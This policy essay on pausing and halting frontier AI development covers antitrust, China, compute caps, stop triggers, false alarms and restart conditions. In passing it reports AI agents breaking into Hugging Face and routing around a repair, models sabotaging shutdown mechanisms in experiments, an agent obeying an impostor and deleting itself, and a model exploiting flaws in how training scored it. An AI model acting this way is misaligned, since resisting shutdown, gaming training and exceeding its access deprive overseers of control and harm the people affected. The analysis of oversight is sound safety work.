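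If labs can choose different auditors, a trailing lab might try to trigger a pause to catch up. It could hire the auditor with the strictest tests and fail them on purpose. The leader would then have to stop, while the lab that failed might keep working on models too weak for the pause to cover. A single auditor makes this harder but has great power over companies that could lose billions of dollars from its mistakes.

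A legal requirement avoids most of these problems, because a lab can't opt out of a law. Leicht and Singer (2026) argue in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that government would have to make any agreed standard binding, since the risk could remain almost as high if one major developer didn't comply. Labs would first have to agree on what to limit, such as a model's abilities, its computing power or the share of resources that goes into new systems.

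### The antitrust problem

Labs that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because scarcity lets them charge more, and a joint delay of better models closely resembles such an agreement. Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI, harming paying subscribers. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits made the opposite complaint, suing five companies, including three of those four, to block further development of the most advanced models.

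AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to shut out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

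The labs may not need a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) states that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Sharing a test result or a security flaw would probably qualify more easily than agreeing not to release a better model before a set date. Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs might avoid the problem by each making a separate agreement with a third party, though they say they are not antitrust experts.

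It is reasonable to suspect that labs agreeing to halt together are acting as a cartel, because a cartel would also say it was protecting the public. An outside body could address this suspicion by making the decision itself. A lab that halts on a regulator's orders hasn't made an agreement with its competitors, and the regulator doesn't profit from higher prices. This is a good argument for an outside authority even if one trusts the labs' motives, because competition law may prevent well-meaning labs from agreeing to halt on their own.

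### The objection about China

A US authority could halt OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not the Chinese lab Moonshot. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would benefit China. The Star reports that President Trump holds a similar view and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although a summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress. The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

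In the race model, this rivalry corresponds to a high e. Each side takes less care the more it fears the other's victory. Amodei shares some of that fear and opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

One reply is that the United States can lengthen its lead and then use some of it for safety. Anthropic argues that stricter export controls on chips and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A six-month halt is twice as long as the current US lead, but it would use up only a quarter to half of that longer one. Mowshowitz agrees that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Anthropic's estimate is a forecast, and the company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

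The foreign policy scholar Hal Brands would seek a bargain with China. His *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026) argues that if the United States is thinking of slowing down, it must get serious about ensuring that China shows similar restraint. In China's first response to the September proposals, a foreign ministry spokesperson called them "fearmongering". But the head of China's security ministry warned around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so parts of the government may have their own reasons for caution. Leicht and Singer think Beijing might change its position once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

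These two replies partly conflict. Leicht and Singer attribute part of China's reaction to its fierce opposition to American containment, and tighter export controls would confirm China's fear of being contained. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for verified limits, but doing so would give up part of its lead.

A third reply is that the lead may not matter so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If a few months' lead isn't decisive, a halt of a few weeks gives up little. This reply is weaker if AI soon begins to improve itself quickly, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference in ability.

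### Pauses and bans that cover everyone

Some people want to stop all the labs at once. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs did not pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar later made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Either measure would prevent one American lab from taking another's place, but neither would bind foreign labs.

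A worldwide pause would have to control something that every lab needs and cannot easily hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting computing power in three ways that depend on one another. Hardware would enforce caps on how much computation a group of chips could perform. A global registry would track chips from the factory to the user. Export controls and production quotas would limit who could obtain them. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

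This approach could reach a lab in any country, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. But some of the hardware controls don't exist yet, and the chips already in data centres were built without them. Inspectors would also have to watch large clusters almost continuously. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible limit on cluster size. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

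A fixed cap also becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a cap that just prevents a dangerous model today would, in two years, allow a training run equivalent to one eight times larger today. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel that can lower the cap quickly, using broad tests of ability to judge how far efficiency has improved. They would not use tests for specific dangers to trigger the pause, because such tests can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of. A cap based on computing power will therefore halt some harmless training runs, but it will apply equally to every lab.

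## How a stop is triggered, carried out and lifted

A cap on computing power prevents some training runs from starting, but somebody still has to notice when a permitted run goes wrong and halt it. Someone decides that the evidence of danger is good enough to order a halt, engineers carry out the order, and someone checks that the work has stopped. Reviewers then look for the cause, and work either restarts or stays halted. Different bodies can handle different steps.

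### What sets off a stop

The lab usually gets the evidence first. Since August 2026, OpenAI has monitored all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, according to The Next Web. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. An outside body has no comparable monitoring, but it could collect reports from victims. Hugging Face, for example, was the first to notice the July break-in but could not tell which lab to call.

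A lab can write down in advance what will make it stop, or judge each case as it arises. Written thresholds can prevent some arguments like those before the Challenger launch, but they still leave room for dispute. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In July some safety experts thought the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have crossed it already, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI sensibly treated doubt as a reason to stop when it paused over Astra in August.

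Thresholds also miss harm that builds up gradually, because an AI agent can go badly wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. No list covers every danger, and OpenAI probably had no rule about agents that build themselves a message board. People can respond to such surprises, but they can also explain them away, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

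Written thresholds and staff judgement work best together if judgement can add stops but not cancel them. A run that crossed a threshold would halt regardless of what staff thought, and staff could also halt a run that had not crossed one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) outlines a US government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Under that plan, staff must report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which work has to stop, which gives managers some warning.

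Even a mandatory trigger works only if someone obeys it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but research that Perez cites found that they do so only about 3 percent of the time.

### Why most alarms are false

When few runs are dangerous, even a good test will mostly raise false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a lab tests 1,000 training runs, 20 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 dangerous runs and 49 harmless ones, so only about 27 percent of the flagged runs (18 of 67) are dangerous.

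The lab should halt every flagged run, even though almost three in four are false alarms. The chance that a flagged run is dangerous is 27 percent, far above society's stop threshold of 1 percent in the earlier example. Long halts would be wasteful because most flagged runs are harmless, but a short stop followed by a closer review avoids most of that waste.

Suppose each flagged run stops for a day while reviewers examine it. They recognise 98 percent of the dangerous runs and clear 80 percent of the harmless ones. The runs they don't clear stay halted for another six weeks.

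| Group of runs | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 0.2% |
| Flagged and halted for a day | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Cleared by reviewers (average) | 0.4 | 39.2 | 0.9% |
| Kept on hold (average) | 17.6 | 9.8 | 64% |

Harmless runs lose about 460 days in total under this arrangement. They would lose about 2,060 if every flagged run stopped for six weeks.

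The review has to be very good at recognising danger. If reviewers caught only 90 percent of the dangerous runs, as the original test did, more than 4 percent of the runs they cleared would be dangerous, over four times society's threshold. A lab should therefore need better evidence to restart a flagged run than to continue an unflagged one, and repeating the same test is unlikely to provide it.

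False alarms also make people stop listening. In 2014 alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant at La Porte, Texas, because pressure was rising. The operators blamed a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. The problem is worse for monitors that check millions of actions by AI agents, because a far smaller share of those actions is dangerous. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous and a monitor were as accurate as the test in the example, more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false. An outside body that received every raw alert would soon be overwhelmed. It would learn more from a record of how staff had resolved the serious ones.

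### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez's study of AI incidents is the best evidence on who stops AI systems in practice. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, what could have. Perez resolved their disagreements and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

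Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these cases. In the other 241, companies suspended or withdrew a system 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times and courts did so 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34 cases, and an automatic cut-off stopped the system in 32. Agencies and courts were responsible for about two-fifths of the stops, so outsiders already play a substantial part in stopping products that are in use.

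Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, nobody could, usually because they lacked the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) and less often because the technology did not exist (126). For autonomous systems, by contrast, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so the study offers little evidence about agents like the ones OpenAI was testing.

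The database is also limited to reported harms, and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely makes the news. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models agreed and found that five needed correcting. The finding about missing authority also depends heavily on one coding rule, which treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Anyone who doubts that technology can reliably filter such content would count many of those cases as technical gaps.

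Perez's survey covers forty instruments, seven of which have binding stop requirements. Only three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies can also order a suspension or recall. None of the seven covers the servers, chips or electricity that a system runs on.

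### Fast stops inside, longer ones outside

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Even if staff use all the time allowed for clearing the alert, OpenAI's Control Room should halt the run about an hour after detection, which is much faster than outside bodies have been.

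| Action | Time taken | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room halts a model's output | Up to 35 seconds | The decision to halt |
| OpenAI's staff clear an alert or pause the run | Up to 30 minutes | The alert |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About a day | Amazon's warning |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX | 3 days | The second crash |
| US order to shut Peach Bottom | About a week | The report of sleeping operators |
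| Court ruling on the federal ban on Anthropic's technology | About six months | The ban |
| European Commission's response to the Hugging Face break-in | Over four months, with no halt | OpenAI's disclosure |

If an agency had learned of the break-in on the day it began and acted as fast as the FAA did in 2019, it would have halted OpenAI's tests at about the time the attack ended.

Outside bodies can act faster if the law lets them issue orders without going to court first. A US workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. But the US environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when there is no time to sue. An AI regulator with a similar power could act within hours, but not within minutes. Some dangers might develop faster than people can respond, and only an automatic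 cut-off would help with those.

This suggests a division of labour in which insiders start a halt and outsiders decide whether it lasts.

| Step | Who does it better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Mostly the lab | It can watch models as they act, though victims may notice harm first |
| First decision | Lab staff or embedded evaluators | They can act within minutes |
| Order | One named contact inside the lab | Engineers can quickly confirm that the order is genuine |
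| Execution | The lab | It controls the systems and knows how to stop them safely |
| Verification | The outside body | The lab may overlook a copy that is still running |
| Review | The outside body, helped by the lab's engineers | The people who missed the problem should not be the only judges of why |
| Restart | The outside body | It does not pay for idle chips |

The outside body would still need its own power to begin a halt, in case the lab ignored the evidence.

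### Stopping without causing harm

Cutting off a model's output does not undo what an agent has already done. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, its connections to other software, the servers that run the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and interrupting one may leave the others working. If a lab stops the model from answering, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. If a customer cuts the agent off from one tool, its program may try another.

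An agent may also resist a stop. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in as many as 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Researchers had designed those tests to provoke resistance. In more realistic scenarios the rate was about 16 percent, and Perez's incident record contains only two such cases. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger who had copied its owner's display name told it to. A stop should therefore work through controls the agent can't change, such as its passwords and network access, and whoever carries it out should check who gave the order.

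Stopping abruptly can be dangerous. A chemical plant holds materials under heat and pressure, and a sudden loss of power can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut it down in a fixed order. On modern trains in Britain, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, because people can get off safely only at a platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. Nobody told them the message had got through, and about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

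A system can also be dangerous after it stops. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

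Halting a training run mostly delays the work, but shutting down a model that hospitals or water companies rely on is riskier. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This risk is a good reason to let the lab's engineers choose the order of steps in a shutdown, while the outside body sets the deadline.

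### Keeping a halt in place

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a quick stop could become a longer one in stages. Any employee, however junior, could halt a training run through a single duty officer. That officer would avoid contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it to internal compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the project's board and a senior government official would hear of it within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to extend the halt.

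Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur might misuse this power but expects that requiring senior approval would limit the damage. Experience on the railways supports this. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, each causing about 19 minutes of delay.

At a private lab, an outside body could take the board's place. The lab could lift a halt by itself within, say, a day if it recorded its reasons and sent them to the outside body. After that, or as soon as a model crossed a written threshold, only the outside body could let work resume. Staff might hesitate to begin a halt that their employer could not end, and the one-day window would make them less hesitant. But the lab could also use the window to lift every halt just before the deadline, so the outside body would have to check a sample of the halts the lab lifted.

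The rules must also specify what happens if the outside body fails to decide in time. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who had run over a warning detonator on the rails to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. A similar default would suit a training run that has crossed a written threshold, which would stay halted until the body decided. After a weaker alarm, it would be fairer for the halt to lapse unless officials renewed it.

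Long halts need reasons specific to the work they stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, criticising the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order halting every lab after one lab's accident would invite the same objection, unless the accident revealed a weakness common to all of them.

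### What a lab must show before restarting

A halt can end on a set date or when the lab meets a condition. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in comments reported by The Next Web that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. The FAA set conditions when it grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019. Neither order had an end date, and airlines could fly the planes again once they had made the changes the agency required, even if the accident investigation was unfinished.

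Restarting before anyone knows the cause can be safe if the repair works regardless of the cause. Boeing enclosed the 787's batteries in steel boxes that would contain a fire however it started. By contrast, OpenAI's repair in early July 2026 closed only the flaw its agents had used, and the agents then found another. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty attempts to train bad behaviour away, because they can teach a model to deceive its developers.

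OpenAI's written promise about Critical models sets a weaker condition for resuming work. As Fortune quotes it, the halt lasts until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards. On a literal reading, work could resume once OpenAI had written the safeguards down, before anyone had shown that they worked. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in its later proposal for documenting frontier runs.

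Hastings-Woodhouse would require a full safety case for a restart, as well as before training, after the first phase of training, before internal use and whenever a model gets new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to write a watertight case for very advanced models before training them, which makes long pauses likely. Staged restarts could make this standard more workable. A lab might first resume small runs without internet access and use the results to argue for larger ones, much as the government let selected users back before Fable 5's full return.

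Reviewers can judge a restart only if the evidence survives. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that show what agents did, so engineers should copy the logs first if there is time. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the company keep its records, but the outside body should receive its own copy at once, so that the lab can't choose which records that body sees. The model's weights should stay under guard at the lab, because a stolen copy could run elsewhere.

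Confirming that a model has stopped is harder. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The agency relied on the company's sworn statement, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a copy survives. OpenAI itself overlooked a version of its halted research model for four days in July. Its Control Room now tracks models across its research systems, so an inspector with access could check what was still running there.

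Outsiders also can't review a halt they don't know about. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back some of a model's training in February 2026, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how training scored it, but didn't disclose this until August. It had also frozen some of its reinforcement learning environments in April. Both decisions look careful, but no outside body could check whether Anthropic had fixed the problems before it continued.

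### Practising a power that people rarely use

A lab may go months without a serious halt, and an outside body may go years. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests timed drills for halting, modelled on CRITIC, a US government system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. The State Department still holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

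An outside body could run similar drills at a lab without warning. It could order a halt to a harmless training run, time each step, and then check for copies still running. The drill should continue through the review and restart, because a body that has never approved a restart may take weeks to approve its first one.

There is some evidence that reminders help. After a man died at a station near Boston when an escalator caught his clothing, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. In July 2026 the same escalator caught another rider, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes.
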